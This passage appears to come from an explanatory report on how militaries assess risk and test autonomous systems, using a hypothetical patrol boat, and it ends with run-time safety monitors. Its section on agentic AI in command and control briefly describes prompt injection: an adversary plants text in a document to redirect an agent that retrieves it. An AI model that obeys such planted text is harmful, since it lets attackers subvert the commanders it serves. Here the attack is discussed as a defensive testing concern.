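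Step 5 is to supervise and evaluate. Supervisors check that people are still applying the controls, and after the mission the unit reviews whether the controls worked. The Navy also recommends key risk indicators, which are early-warning measurements, each with a threshold and an agreed response. For the patrol boat, these could be the closest distance to any vessel, the number of tracks the sensors lost and the number of operator takeovers. If the boat passed within 100 metres of another vessel twice in a week, the commander might suspend dusk patrols, and the staff would then repeat step 2. They would also need to repeat step 2 after a software update, since their evidence came from the previous version.

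The Army warns that people start to neglect controls after a long period without accidents. An operator's trust in an autonomous system can likewise rise with every uneventful trip, so supervision may be weakest when it is most needed.

### How engineers judge the software

The staff's choice of "unlikely" depends partly on safety work that engineers did before the navy received the boat. US defence programmes do this work under a separate standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*. The department also applies the standard to autonomous weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

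For most hazards, engineers use a matrix much like the Army's. They treat software differently because its probability of failure is, in the standard's words, "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data. Engineers can run a thousand pumps and count how many wear out, but software doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause failures whenever the right conditions arise.

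The engineers assess how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has. They place each software function in one of five control categories and combine the category with the severity to get a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work. The patrol-boat examples in this table are illustrative.

| Control category | What the software does | Patrol-boat example | Index if failure could kill |
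|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone or anything to detect a fault and step in safely | An emergency turn seconds before a collision | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | Following a route while a separate monitor can stop the engines | 1 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent back-ups | A course change that needs the operator's confirmation, with back-up sensors | 2 |
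| Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator needn't act to avoid an accident | Traffic statistics for planning patrols | 3 |
| No safety impact | Neither controls nor informs anything that matters for safety | Storing old patrol video | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. At index 4 they need to carry out only safety-specific tests, and at index 5 they need to do nothing further.

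"Autonomous" here means that nothing can intervene before the harm occurs, regardless of whether the software learned its behaviour or chooses its own goals. When a failure could kill, the autonomous and semi-autonomous categories both lead to index 1, so adding a monitor with time to stop the patrol boat may make it safer but doesn't reduce the analysis and testing required.

If a programme skips the work that index 1 requires, the programme manager must either pay for that work or prepare a formal assessment so that someone can accept a High risk. A representative of the people who will run the boat must also formally agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk.

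The required work suits hand-written software better than machine-learned software, because engineers cannot tell how learned software will behave by reading its code. The programme could complete its code analysis and still learn very little about whether the boat detects dinghies. It would be more honest to record that the analysis cannot settle this and to treat the risk as High, but doing so would make the boat harder to approve, so the programme has a reason to avoid it.

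Engineers must also choose controls in a set order. They should eliminate the hazard by design if they can, then change the design to reduce it, then add safety devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, and the Department of Defense wants programmes to avoid relying on them alone when someone could die. An operator's vigilance over the boat is therefore one of the weakest controls. The Volvo experiment, in which watchful drivers still crashed, supports this ranking.

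The standard dates from 2012. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in it, and that a revision F would follow only if the group recommended one and the council in charge of defence standards approved it. The current text is the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is revision E with changes about civilian harm. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to revision E, and there is no public sign of a revision F. The International Electrotechnical Commission is also drafting a standard on the safety of complex defence systems, *Systems engineering* (2025), and plans to publish it in April 2027.

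### Why written risks might improve trust

Writing down risks supports what Lee and See call specificity, because it gives people particular claims to check. Suppose the worksheet for a patrol boat records that the boat may miss wooden craft against a low sun, that it must therefore stay out of the ferry lane, and that a named commander accepted the remaining risk. An operator can check whether the sun is low, a skipper can report a near miss, and an investigator can ask the commander why the patrol went ahead. Someone who just feels that the boat is safe will find it hard to say what would change their mind. Naming the commander also gives the operator a person to trust or blame, which the boat cannot be.

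But a worksheet can make people more confident than they should be, as the report format did with the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship. An operator who sees only "Residual risk: Medium" on a form won't learn from it about the wooden dinghies. So it matters whether the routine makes operations safer or only produces reassuring paperwork.

### Does it reduce accidents?

The U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 3500.39* (1997) credited operational risk management with "dramatic results" in reducing losses since 1991. At the time, the Army's flying record seemed to support this. In the mid-1990s the Army had 0.64 serious flying accidents per 100,000 flight hours, about half the Air Force's rate of 1.25. A senior safety officer said the Army was convinced that risk management was the cause or the main contributor.

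The comparison is weak evidence, since the two services fly different aircraft on different missions. Accident rates had also been falling for decades before the routine existed. The Air Force's most serious accidents fell from about 44 per 100,000 flight hours in 1947 to 2.33 in 1983. After it adopted operational risk management in 1996, the rate stayed around 1.5. Better aircraft, training and maintenance must explain most of the earlier fall, and could explain part of any later fall.

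Serious accidents are also too rare for small improvements to show up quickly. An air force that flies two million hours a year at 1.5 serious accidents per 100,000 hours should expect about 30 accidents a year, but chance alone would typically move the total up or down by five or six. If risk management prevented 15 per cent of accidents, the expected total would fall by four or five, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance in a single year.

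Units also tend to adopt the routine after a bad year. In 1998 the Navy's centre for advanced air-combat training had a spike in crashes and responded with a plan based on operational risk management. A later study compared the crash rates in the ten years before the plan and the ten years after. The rate would probably have fallen after the spike whatever the centre did, so this comparison can easily give the plan too much credit.

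Even a real reduction in past accidents might not carry over to the patrol boat. *Analysis of the Effectiveness of the F-15E Risk Management During Peacetime Operations* reports that 80 per cent of the Air Force's most serious accidents involve human factors. Many familiar controls, such as rest, briefings and supervision, work on people, so they still help the operator on shore but cannot fix a detector that does not recognise a wooden hull.

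Overall, it is plausible that the routine prevents some accidents, but the evidence is too weak to say how many.

### Where units fall short

Grice and Snowden, writing for the Army's safety centre in *USACRC Safety Shorts* (2024), report that accident investigations often find that a unit completed only the first three steps. The unit identified its hazards and chose controls, but didn't carry out the controls or check them. Some soldiers copy hazards and controls from someone else's worksheet. This evidence comes only from missions that ended in accidents, so it doesn't show how often units skip steps 4 and 5 without an accident. The pattern still matters for the harbour commander, whose Medium rating depends on someone loading and checking a keep-out zone.

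In 2021 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, similarly reported that Army and Marine Corps units inconsistently managed the risks of driving tactical vehicles. Even basic measures such as speed limits and seat belts were ad hoc. One reason was that the services had not clearly defined what first-line supervisors should do. The harbour commander could make the same mistake by assuming that the operator will check the boat's software version, while the operator assumes that the engineers have done it.

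In December 2024 Major Courtney Zimmerman, an instructor at Fort Leonard Wood, called the Army's application of risk management "broken". Zimmerman's main concern was that planning staffs seldom explain how a hazard would affect the force or the mission, so the process has little influence on commanders' decisions.

Gervais and Brookshire (2023) describe a division-level exercise in which the protection chief followed the Army's method, listing each enemy threat with its controls and residual risk, but losses kept surprising the staff and the commanding general. Gervais and Brookshire think the method works well from a squad up to a company. In a division, though, they say a general with more than 25 years of service learns from it only that war is dangerous, not when and where the losses will come or which decision they should prompt. They recommend linking each major risk to a place, a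 phase of the operation and a decision.

The ordinary method can handle one patrol boat. A commander with thirty boats from several makers would have the same difficulty as the general, especially if a shared software fault affected all the boats on the same evening.

### What the matrix hides

A unit can carry out every step and still get a misleading answer from the risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 per cent. They can give the same rating to very different risks, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When the worst accidents are also the rarest, as they often are, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

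This can happen on the patrol boat. Suppose the staff read "occasional" as one patrol in 2,000 and "unlikely" as one in 100,000. Hitting a dinghy is occasional and kills one person, while causing a ferry accident is unlikely and kills 100. Over 100,000 patrols, the dinghy collisions would kill about 50 people and the ferry accident 100. But the matrix rates the dinghy risk High and the ferry risk Medium. Both accidents count as catastrophic, because that category starts at a single death and has no upper limit.

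Risk matrices also differ in how they rate similar accidents. A fatal accident that planners consider unlikely is a Medium risk in the Army's matrix. In the Department of the Navy's guide, it is "minor", the second-lowest of five levels. Under MIL-STD-882E, a fatal accident that is "unlikely, but possible" over the life of an item is Serious, the second-highest of four. The categories don't correspond exactly, but an Army officer and a Navy officer could rate the same boat differently because they use different matrices.

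Planners use the matrix to sort hazards for attention, and nobody expects it to measure risk precisely. The U.S. Army tells soldiers that technical competence, experience and lessons learned matter more than any risk code. Relying on judgement is reasonable when planners have experience of the hazard. Experienced drivers, for example, know roughly how often convoys crash on wet roads. But nobody has comparable experience of a new boat with a learned detector, so the advice leaves the staff with little to go on.

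A single probability can also be the wrong description of learned behaviour. A detector that misses one dinghy in 1,000 might miss them at random, or it might miss every dinghy in one rare condition, such as a low sun directly behind the target. Both patterns give the same average and the same place in the risk matrix, but they call for different controls. Random misses call for a second sensor or a lower speed, while the unit could avoid the other kind by keeping the boat away from that sun angle. An enemy who discovered the blind spot could also exploit it, and the average would then no longer predict how often the detector misses. Finding the conditions in which the boat fails may therefore be more useful than agreeing on a single number, although testers can estimate failure rates for some conditions.

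### Looking for unsafe commands instead of probabilities

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards without probabilities. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the method, and she and John Thomas describe it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). They start from the observation that accidents can happen even when no component fails. For example, the software in the Patriot that shot down the Tornado applied its criteria as written. A fault tree that looked only for broken parts could have missed that cause.

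In the first of STPA's four steps, analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the patrol boat, the loss is someone's death and the hazard is that the boat gets too close to another vessel. In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and components control which others, and what feedback they get. The commander directs the operator, the operator directs the navigation software, and the software directs the engines and rudder. Sensor data and reports flow the other way.

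Next, the analysts work out when each command would be unsafe. The danger can come from not giving the command, giving it in the wrong situation, giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Finally, they identify the scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command, such as a missing signal or an operator's mistaken belief about what the boat has detected.

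Applying this to the harbour plan reveals a problem with one of the controls. The staff wanted the boat to stop if it lost its radio link, which looked on the worksheet like it reduced risk. But if the boat lost the link while crossing the ferry lane at dusk, it would sit unlit and motionless in front of a ferry. A better rule would make the boat switch on its lights and leave the lane before stopping.

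The operator may not know when to give the command to stop. If the operator's screen shows only the vessels that the software has detected, a dinghy that the software misses won't appear, and the operator will see clear water and have no reason to intervene. Telling the operator to pay more attention wouldn't help, but the unit could fix the problem by also showing the raw camera picture.

Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods, STPA identified the same causes and additional ones, often involving software and people. These claims come from the method's developers. The results also depend on the diagram, because analysts will not examine a connection they forgot to draw. STPA cannot show how often the detector will miss a dinghy, or whether the combined risk from forty unsafe commands is acceptable for a patrol.

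The harbour staff could use STPA to find hazards in step 1 and to check their controls in step 3, then return to the matrix for the commander's decision. They would still have to justify the rating "unlikely", but they could now ask testers to try specific cases, such as a wooden dinghy against a low sun or a lost link in the middle of the ferry lane.

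## What testing can and cannot show

The harbour staff rated a collision "unlikely" after adding their controls, but the Army puts no number on that word. Testers can estimate the collision rate by running the boat for many hours and counting collisions. Suppose the staff would accept fewer than one collision per 10,000 hours, which is about three and a half years of patrols at eight hours a night.

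### How long a clean record has to be

If collisions happen at random at a constant rate r, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. Testers look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time, and rule out anything higher:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/T

After T hours without a collision, the 95 per cent upper limit on the collision rate is 3/T. Lowering that limit to one collision per 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a collision. One boat running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and ten boats would need about four months.

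If one collision occurs, the test must be long enough that a boat averaging one collision per 10,000 hours would have no more than one collision only 5 per cent of the time. Solving e^(−rT) × (1 + rT) = 0.05, where r is the collision rate and T is the length of the test, gives rT ≈ 4.74, or about 47,400 hours. Testers must decide before they start how many collisions to allow. If they plan for 30,000 hours and extend the test to 47,400 only because a collision happened, the same boat will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

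The same arithmetic applies to Singapore's boats. They have run for 1,000 hours at sea without an intervention, which implies, at 95 per cent confidence, that they need one less than once every 330 hours or so. They have also covered 12 million kilometres in simulation, or roughly 260,000 hours at 25 knots. With no collisions, that would put the upper limit at about one collision per 86,000 hours, but only if the simulator accurately represented conditions at sea.

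A clean-run test also rejects many good boats. A boat with a true rate of one collision per 30,000 hours is three times as safe as the staff require, but it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing a 30,000-hour test without a collision. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one per 285,000 hours. A rate that looks acceptable for one boat may not be acceptable for a fleet. Thirty boats patrolling eight hours a night would run for 87,600 hours a year, and at one collision per 10,000 hours they would have nearly nine collisions a year.

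### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The 3/T limit holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions resemble those of use, and the software stays the same.

Test hours are not independent evidence when they repeat the same conditions. If the boat spent 30,000 hours circling the same moored tankers in calm weather, testers would learn little after the first few laps. Ten boats that meet the same ferry on the same evening also do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

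A limit on the average collision rate is weak evidence about the rate in rare conditions. If only 300 of the test hours, or 1 per cent, had a low sun behind small craft, they would show only that collisions in that light happen less often than once per 100 hours. A boat on dusk patrol spends far more than 1 per cent of its time in that light.

The hardest condition to meet is that the software stays the same. Strictly, an update resets the count of hours to zero, so a navy that updates its boats every month would need more than 40 boats running around the clock to collect 30,000 hours on one version.

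### When the target is out of reach

Engineers often want flight-control software to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours of testing, or more than 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such a low rate.

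Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to have separate teams write versions of the program and to choose the output by majority vote. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are unrelated, both fail together only once in a million. But in experiments, separately written programs had tended to fail on the same inputs, and showing that versions fail independently at very low rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing. The harbour staff would face the same difficulty if they bought a second dinghy detector from another company. Both detectors might depend on a camera that the sun dazzles, so the staff could not simply multiply the two miss rates. The second way is to fit a curve to falling failure rates and extrapolate, but Butler and Finelli found that this still required excessive testing.

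Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles of driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Showing that they are 20 per cent safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. The harbour commander has to make this second kind of comparison, because the alternative to the autonomous boat is a crewed one, and comparing two low rates takes far more evidence than showing that one rate is below a fixed limit.

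Testing can support a claim of one collision per 10,000 hours, at some expense, but not one per 10 million hours. The stronger claim also requires other evidence.

### How prior evidence can shorten a test

Engineers have usually reviewed the design, checked the collision rules and tested components before an autonomous boat goes to sea. Bayesian statistics combines what people believed before a test with what the test found, and the Department of Defense encourages testers of autonomous systems to use it. But testers can get almost any answer by choosing a convenient starting belief.

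Conservative Bayesian inference limits that danger by asking engineers for only a small claim and then making the worst assumptions consistent with it. Suppose engineers have confidence c that the boat's collision rate is no higher than a good rate g. The staff want to know how sure they can be, after T hours without a collision, that the rate is no higher than their limit b. The pessimistic calculation supposes that if the engineers are right, the boat only just achieves g, and that if they are wrong, its rate is just above b, where a bad boat is most likely to have a clean run by luck. The resulting confidence is

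c × e^(−gT) / [c × e^(−gT) + (1 − c) × e^(−bT)]

With b at one collision per 10,000 hours and g at one per 100,000, the staff would need these clean runs to be 95 per cent sure:

| Engineers' confidence before the test | Hours without a collision |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 32,700 |
| 80 per cent | 17,300 |
| 90 per cent | 8,300 |
| 95 per cent | None |

Engineers who are half sure need no less continuous running than the plain calculation requires, while being 90 per cent sure shortens it by more than two years. The last row shows a limit of the method, because there the engineers' opinion has replaced the test.

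The saving is therefore only as justified as the value chosen for c. The reasons for that value must apply to this boat in these conditions, and engineers must have fixed it before seeing the test results. They might defend 90 per cent for written collision rules that they have reviewed line by line. That figure is much harder to defend for a learned detector, because they can learn little about its behaviour from its code. The earlier conditions on the test hours also still apply.

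Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They found that prior knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety, but some targets are still too demanding to verify in practice.

### Choosing what to test

Running the boat until it collides with something is a slow way to find its faults. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions, so its 2025 guidebook is mostly about choosing which ones to test.

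Testers start by breaking the mission into tasks. For the patrol boat, these might be following the route, detecting small craft, giving way to a ferry and returning home after losing the radio link. For each task, they list what the boat must do, where, when and alongside whom. They test the pieces before the whole, starting with, for example, the camera and the software that detects dinghies in its images. They then test all the components that build the boat's picture of its surroundings, then the complete boat, then several boats together. Good results for the pieces do not guarantee that the whole boat will work well, because some faults appear only when the pieces interact.

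At each stage testers move between cheap tests and realistic ones:

1. They run the software through a very large number of simulated scenes, faster than real time.
2. They set aside conditions in which it always succeeds or always fails, since repeating those teaches them little.
3. They take the uncertain conditions to more realistic tests, and eventually to sea.
4. If the results agree, they add components or harder conditions and start again. If not, they correct the simulator and repeat the simulated runs.

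Some tests fall between simulation and normal operation at sea. Testers can run the software on the boat's own computer to check that it decides in time. They can also send the real boat into empty water and feed simulated ferries into its sensors, so that nobody is hurt if it turns too late.

Boundary testing focuses on conditions where performance changes quickly. Suppose the simulated detector finds a dinghy at 400 metres when the sun is 20 degrees from the line of sight, but at only 60 metres when it is 10 degrees away. Testers would then concentrate on the angles in between to find the limit beyond which the boat should not sail. In failure-path testing, testers deliberately cause faults, such as cutting the radio link in the middle of the ferry lane, corrupting the position data or overloading the computer, and check whether the boat responds safely.

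Hazard analysis can also suggest cases to test. The department describes a team that applied STPA, the method of looking for unsafe commands, to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the required airworthiness and safety reviews, but the team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures.

Because testers pick hard cases on purpose, they cannot use the results directly in the 3/T formula. Suppose the detector misses 30 of 1,000 dinghies, or 3 per cent, against a low sun. If 2 per cent of the dinghies on a real patrol appear in that light, this condition adds about six misses per 10,000 dinghies. The staff need both percentages and can get the second only by watching the harbour. The total leaves out any condition that nobody thought of, however dangerous it is.

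### Certificates and growth curves

The department suggests approving an autonomous system one task at a time, much as a service qualifies a person. The patrol boat might first earn a certificate for open water by day, then for the harbour by day, and only later for the harbour at dusk. Testers would withhold the certificate for any task without enough evidence. This suits both testers and operators, because it gives operators specific tasks to trust the boat with. But a list of tasks can miss the transitions between them, such as when the boat leaves open water ten minutes late, in failing light. The department also concedes that judging complicated decisions is partly subjective.

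Growth curves show whether a system is improving. Testers count serious failures, losses of control or wrong decisions as test hours accumulate and engineers fix faults, then fit a curve to the totals. In one common model, total failures rise as a power of test time. If a prototype had 20 failures in its first 1,000 hours and 40 by the end of 4,000, the total would be growing in proportion to the square root of test time, and the current rate would be one failure per 200 hours.

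That curve helps a programme manager see whether the fixes are working, but projecting it forward is much riskier. On the same curve, the boat would not reach one failure per 10,000 hours until it had run for ten million hours. Engineers might do better than projected by finding one big fault, or worse if the next fix introduces a new one. Most such models also ignore changes in the environment, so moving the trials from a busy port to a quiet bay could look like progress. Zhao and colleagues similarly object to companies extrapolating from the falling number of times human drivers take over from self-driving cars. They consider such extrapolation unsuitable for claims about safety.

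### Where simulation and the sea disagree

Engineers call the difference between simulated and real performance the reality gap. Simulated water may lack the glare, spray and odd wakes that confuse a camera. Speeding up the simulation can distort the result, because some decision software works properly only in real time. The people who build the simulator may also overlook the same things as those who built the boat. If nobody remembered that wood reflects radar poorly, the simulated wooden dinghies will be too easy to detect, and every run will repeat the mistake.

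The Department of Defense therefore prefers government-owned simulators that are independent of the developer. It also wants testers to compare the averages and spread of simulated and live results. A small number of live trials can expose a bad simulator quickly. Suppose the simulator predicts one missed dinghy in 1,000 and the real boat misses three out of 50. If the prediction were right, at least three misses would occur in only about one in 50,000 such sets of trials. Fifty live trials without a miss would be much weaker evidence that the simulator is right, because by the 3/T rule they are also consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6 per cent.

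Live trials are better for showing that a simulator is wrong than for confirming that it is right. Testers can learn more from them by choosing situations in which a wrong simulator's errors would probably show, such as a wet lens at dusk, and by trying many conditions instead of repeating one.

Checking simulations costs money, and programmes do not always set enough aside. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees realistic testing of weapons, the office refused to approve one test plan and one overall test strategy in fiscal year 2025 that lacked the resources to check their simulations properly.

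### When an enemy chooses the conditions

A failure rate describes what happens when nobody is trying to cause the failure. If an enemy knew of the detector's weakness and sent every boat from the direction of the sun, the harbour staff's misses would rise from six per 10,000 to 300.

Adversarial testing is meant to find such weaknesses before the enemy does. Testers jam the link, feed false positions, disguise a small craft to confuse the camera, or use software that searches for the inputs most likely to cause a mistake. A learned component may be weak in surprising ways. The department gives the example of a vision system that brakes for a certain shade of red instead of for stop signs. The system would score perfectly in tests that used only stop signs, but an opponent could stop the vehicle with a red tarpaulin.

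Testers can only try the attacks they think of. They can record which attacks they tried, what the attackers knew about the boat and how long they had, but they cannot calculate from this the probability that a real enemy will fail, because the enemy will choose an attack after seeing the defence. DOT&E also warns that rival powers are developing weapons faster than testers can model them accurately. For recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes, testers had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

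Friendly forces change the conditions too. The US military designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for fixed targets such as buildings, and crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Skilled crews can adapt a weapon this way because they notice when a method is not working. If a commander sends an autonomous patrol boat to escort a convoy, its earlier test results may not apply, and there may be nobody aboard to notice.

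### What an update does to old results

After each update, testers need to work out which earlier results depended on the part that changed. They would never finish if they repeated every test, but if they assume that nothing important has changed, a small fix can cause a large accident.

Code isolation can reduce the testing that a software update needs. Developers keep safety-critical software, such as the collision-avoidance rules, separate from the rest so that a fault in one part cannot spread to the other. Testers can then approve a new map display after a short check and save the thorough tests for changes to steering. This works only if the parts are truly separate, which testers must also establish. A display that hides a dinghy from the operator could cause a collision even if the steering code is unchanged.

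A retrained detector is a harder case because training adjusts a large share of the model's numbers at once, so no part is clearly unaffected. The new version may find more dinghies overall but miss the ones against a low sun that the old version found. Testers therefore run every version through a fixed set of scenes, a practice called regression testing. If the new detector finds the dinghy in all of 5,000 scenes, its miss rate on scenes like those is probably below 0.06 per cent. That inference is weaker if the developers have seen the scenes, because they can tune the detector to pass. For the same reason, the Department of Defense wants test data kept apart from training data, and wants testers to refresh it as conditions and threats change.

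Hours at sea with an earlier version can still count if engineers have good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. In the Bayesian calculation, those hours help justify the value of c. If the engineers cannot explain why the change is harmless, they should lower c, and the boat then needs more hours at sea.

Some systems keep learning after a unit starts using them, so a test result describes only the system as it was when tested. The department warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a system adapts so much to everyday conditions that it loses most of its original training. A boat that learned from six months of quiet nights might forget how to handle a crowded regatta. Testing therefore has to continue after delivery, with regular trials and teams that try to make the system fail. But the department acknowledges that current policy does not always support this and that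 contracts may not provide for it.

### What the Pentagon's test office found

In the year to September 2025, DOT&E judged the realistic testing of 26 systems. It found the tests adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The shortcomings included units receiving equipment before realistic tests, test versions that differed from the ones units received, weak simulations and too little data. Each of these problems removes something a commander needs in order to rely on a test result.

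The office also judges whether a system is effective, meaning a unit can accomplish its mission with it, and suitable, which covers reliability, safety and training.

| Verdict | Year to September 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Tests adequate | 16 of 26 | Similar |
| Effective | 4 of 11 | 89 of 167 |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 | 77 of 159 |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 | 40 of 132 |

These figures cover all kinds of equipment, from radars to personnel software, and do not measure autonomous systems separately. The numbers for a single year are also small. If the office's long-run rate were still 53 per cent, it would find four or fewer of 11 systems effective about one year in five. It may matter more to a commander that in ten of the office's 28 evaluations, early tests had not produced enough data for a full assessment.

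Two of its projects dealt directly with uncrewed machines. Project VESUVIUS examines how naval headquarters should use robotic and autonomous systems alongside allies, and had its first field test in the summer of 2025. EVADE concerns uncrewed aircraft that take off vertically and support ground troops, and its team flew demonstrations in Maryland and North Dakota. Both are meant to help the services document how to use the machines. The office reported no failure rates for either project, so a commander can draw ideas about tactics from them but can't estimate a rate such as one collision per 10,000 hours.

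To expand autonomy testing, the office recommends a trustworthy simulated range where developers can run a system's real software and hardware, and test ranges with enough space and radio frequencies to test many uncrewed systems at once. It is also about to study which skills its testers lack after recent staff cuts.

### Systems built on language models

Another of the office's projects has been testing written procedures for headquarters staff who summarise documents with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Newer software does much more than summarise. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, using other software and remembering what it has done.

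*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether established test methods work on such systems. It takes 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions that the practices rely on. It concludes that agents weaken all eight.

Several of these problems are closely related to the conditions behind 3/T. If an agent remembers last week's planning session, its trials are not independent. An agent that decides which sources to consult also partly chooses its own test conditions. A tester who changes the scenario may therefore also change what information the agent sees, and then cannot tell which change caused the result. An agent's memory can also alter its behaviour without any software update to alert testers that their old evidence no longer applies.

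Testers also have to judge an agent on a whole sequence of steps, whereas they can mark a detector right or wrong on each image. If an agent got each step right 99 per cent of the time and the steps were independent, it would complete a 50-step task without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. In practice each step affects the next, so testers cannot work out the success rate for the whole task from the rate for single steps. The final answer can also look right even when the agent took an unsafe action along the way.

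In one of the paper's invented scenarios, software suggests moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also suggests moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts cases into types and samples one of each could put both under "reassign a unit" and test only the harmless one.

Text that an agent reads can also act as an instruction. An enemy who plants a sentence in a document may be able to redirect an agent that retrieves it, and checking the document's format will not catch this. The patrol boat's collision software, by contrast, cannot take instructions from the vessels it detects.

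Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and inferred the problems mostly from how agents and test methods work. They used public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The paper identifies where test results could mislead but doesn't measure how often they do. Its reasoning about memory and agents choosing their own sources is still hard to dismiss, because developers advertise those features.

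They recommend claiming less. Testers cannot show that an agent is safe for command and control in general, but may be able to support narrower claims if testing methods mature. To do so, they would set tight limits on the mission, build in rules that the agent cannot break, judge whole sequences of steps and measure how much the results vary between identical runs. For the software that plans the harbour patrols, one such claim might be that it never routes a boat through the ferry lane after dark. Testers could check this on complete planning sessions, including long ones in which the software has built up a memory, and repeat the check every few weeks even if nobody has announced an update.

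## How limits and monitors control a system while it runs

Something outside a planning agent has to enforce the rules it cannot break, and the same is true of limits on the patrol boat. Engineers do this through run-time assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor overrides a complex controller that is about to break a safety limit. The commander can use tests to estimate how often the boat is likely to make a mistake, while a monitor steps in as the mistake happens. Engineers class a monitor as a safety device, which they choose before relying on an operator's vigilance.

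### How the monitor decides

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the central idea as separating the job of staying safe from everything else the controller does. On the patrol boat, the cycle could run several times a second:

1. The navigation software proposes a command, such as holding course at 25 knots.
2. The monitor predicts the boat's position and speed a moment later if the boat carries out that command.
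3. From there, the monitor predicts what would happen if the boat switched to its backup, a simple manoeuvre such as full astern.
4. If the backup would still keep the boat clear of other vessels, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup takes over at once, while it can still work.
5. When the danger has passed, the monitor returns control to the navigation software.

A monitor that only checked whether the boat had hit something, or was about to, would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer brake in time.

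In symbols, x is the boat's current state (its position and speed), u_des is the command that the software proposes, and u_b is the backup command. F(x, u) is the state that the monitor predicts after command u. A is the set of states that break no limit, and S is the smaller set of states from which the backup can keep the boat inside A indefinitely. The command that reaches the engines is

u = u_des, if F(x, u_des) is in S

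u = u_b, otherwise

A boat heading at speed v towards an obstacle d metres away, with a maximum braking rate a, is in S when v² ≤ 2ad. If the boat can slow by 0.5 metres per second every second, it needs about 165 metres to stop from 25 knots and 17 metres from 8 knots. Suppose a low sun prevents the sensors from detecting a dinghy until it is 60 metres away. At 8 knots the boat can easily stop in time, but at 25 knots it is already outside S when the dinghy is detected, and a monitor cannot stop it in time by braking. The staff could use the formula to set a speed limit, which would be about 15 knots before allowing for any delay.

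For a more complicated vehicle, engineers often cannot write S as a formula. The monitor instead simulates the backup manoeuvre on board. It checks that every point of the manoeuvre is in A and that the last point is somewhere the vehicle can safely stay, for example by stopping if it is a boat or circling if it is a fixed-wing aircraft. The patrol boat's manoeuvre must end outside the ferry lane. Long predictions are less reliable because small errors in the starting data grow.

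Designers must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If the monitor does this as soon as the triggering condition clears, the boat may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers. Some monitors therefore keep the backup in control until the vehicle meets a separate release condition or a person has looked at the problem.

### Where the method comes from

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the idea to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues, who named it the Simplex architecture, and a 2001 paper by Sha, who applied it to aircraft. Sha wanted a simple, dependable controller to protect a high-performance one that engineers could not fully check. He called this "using simplicity to control complexity".

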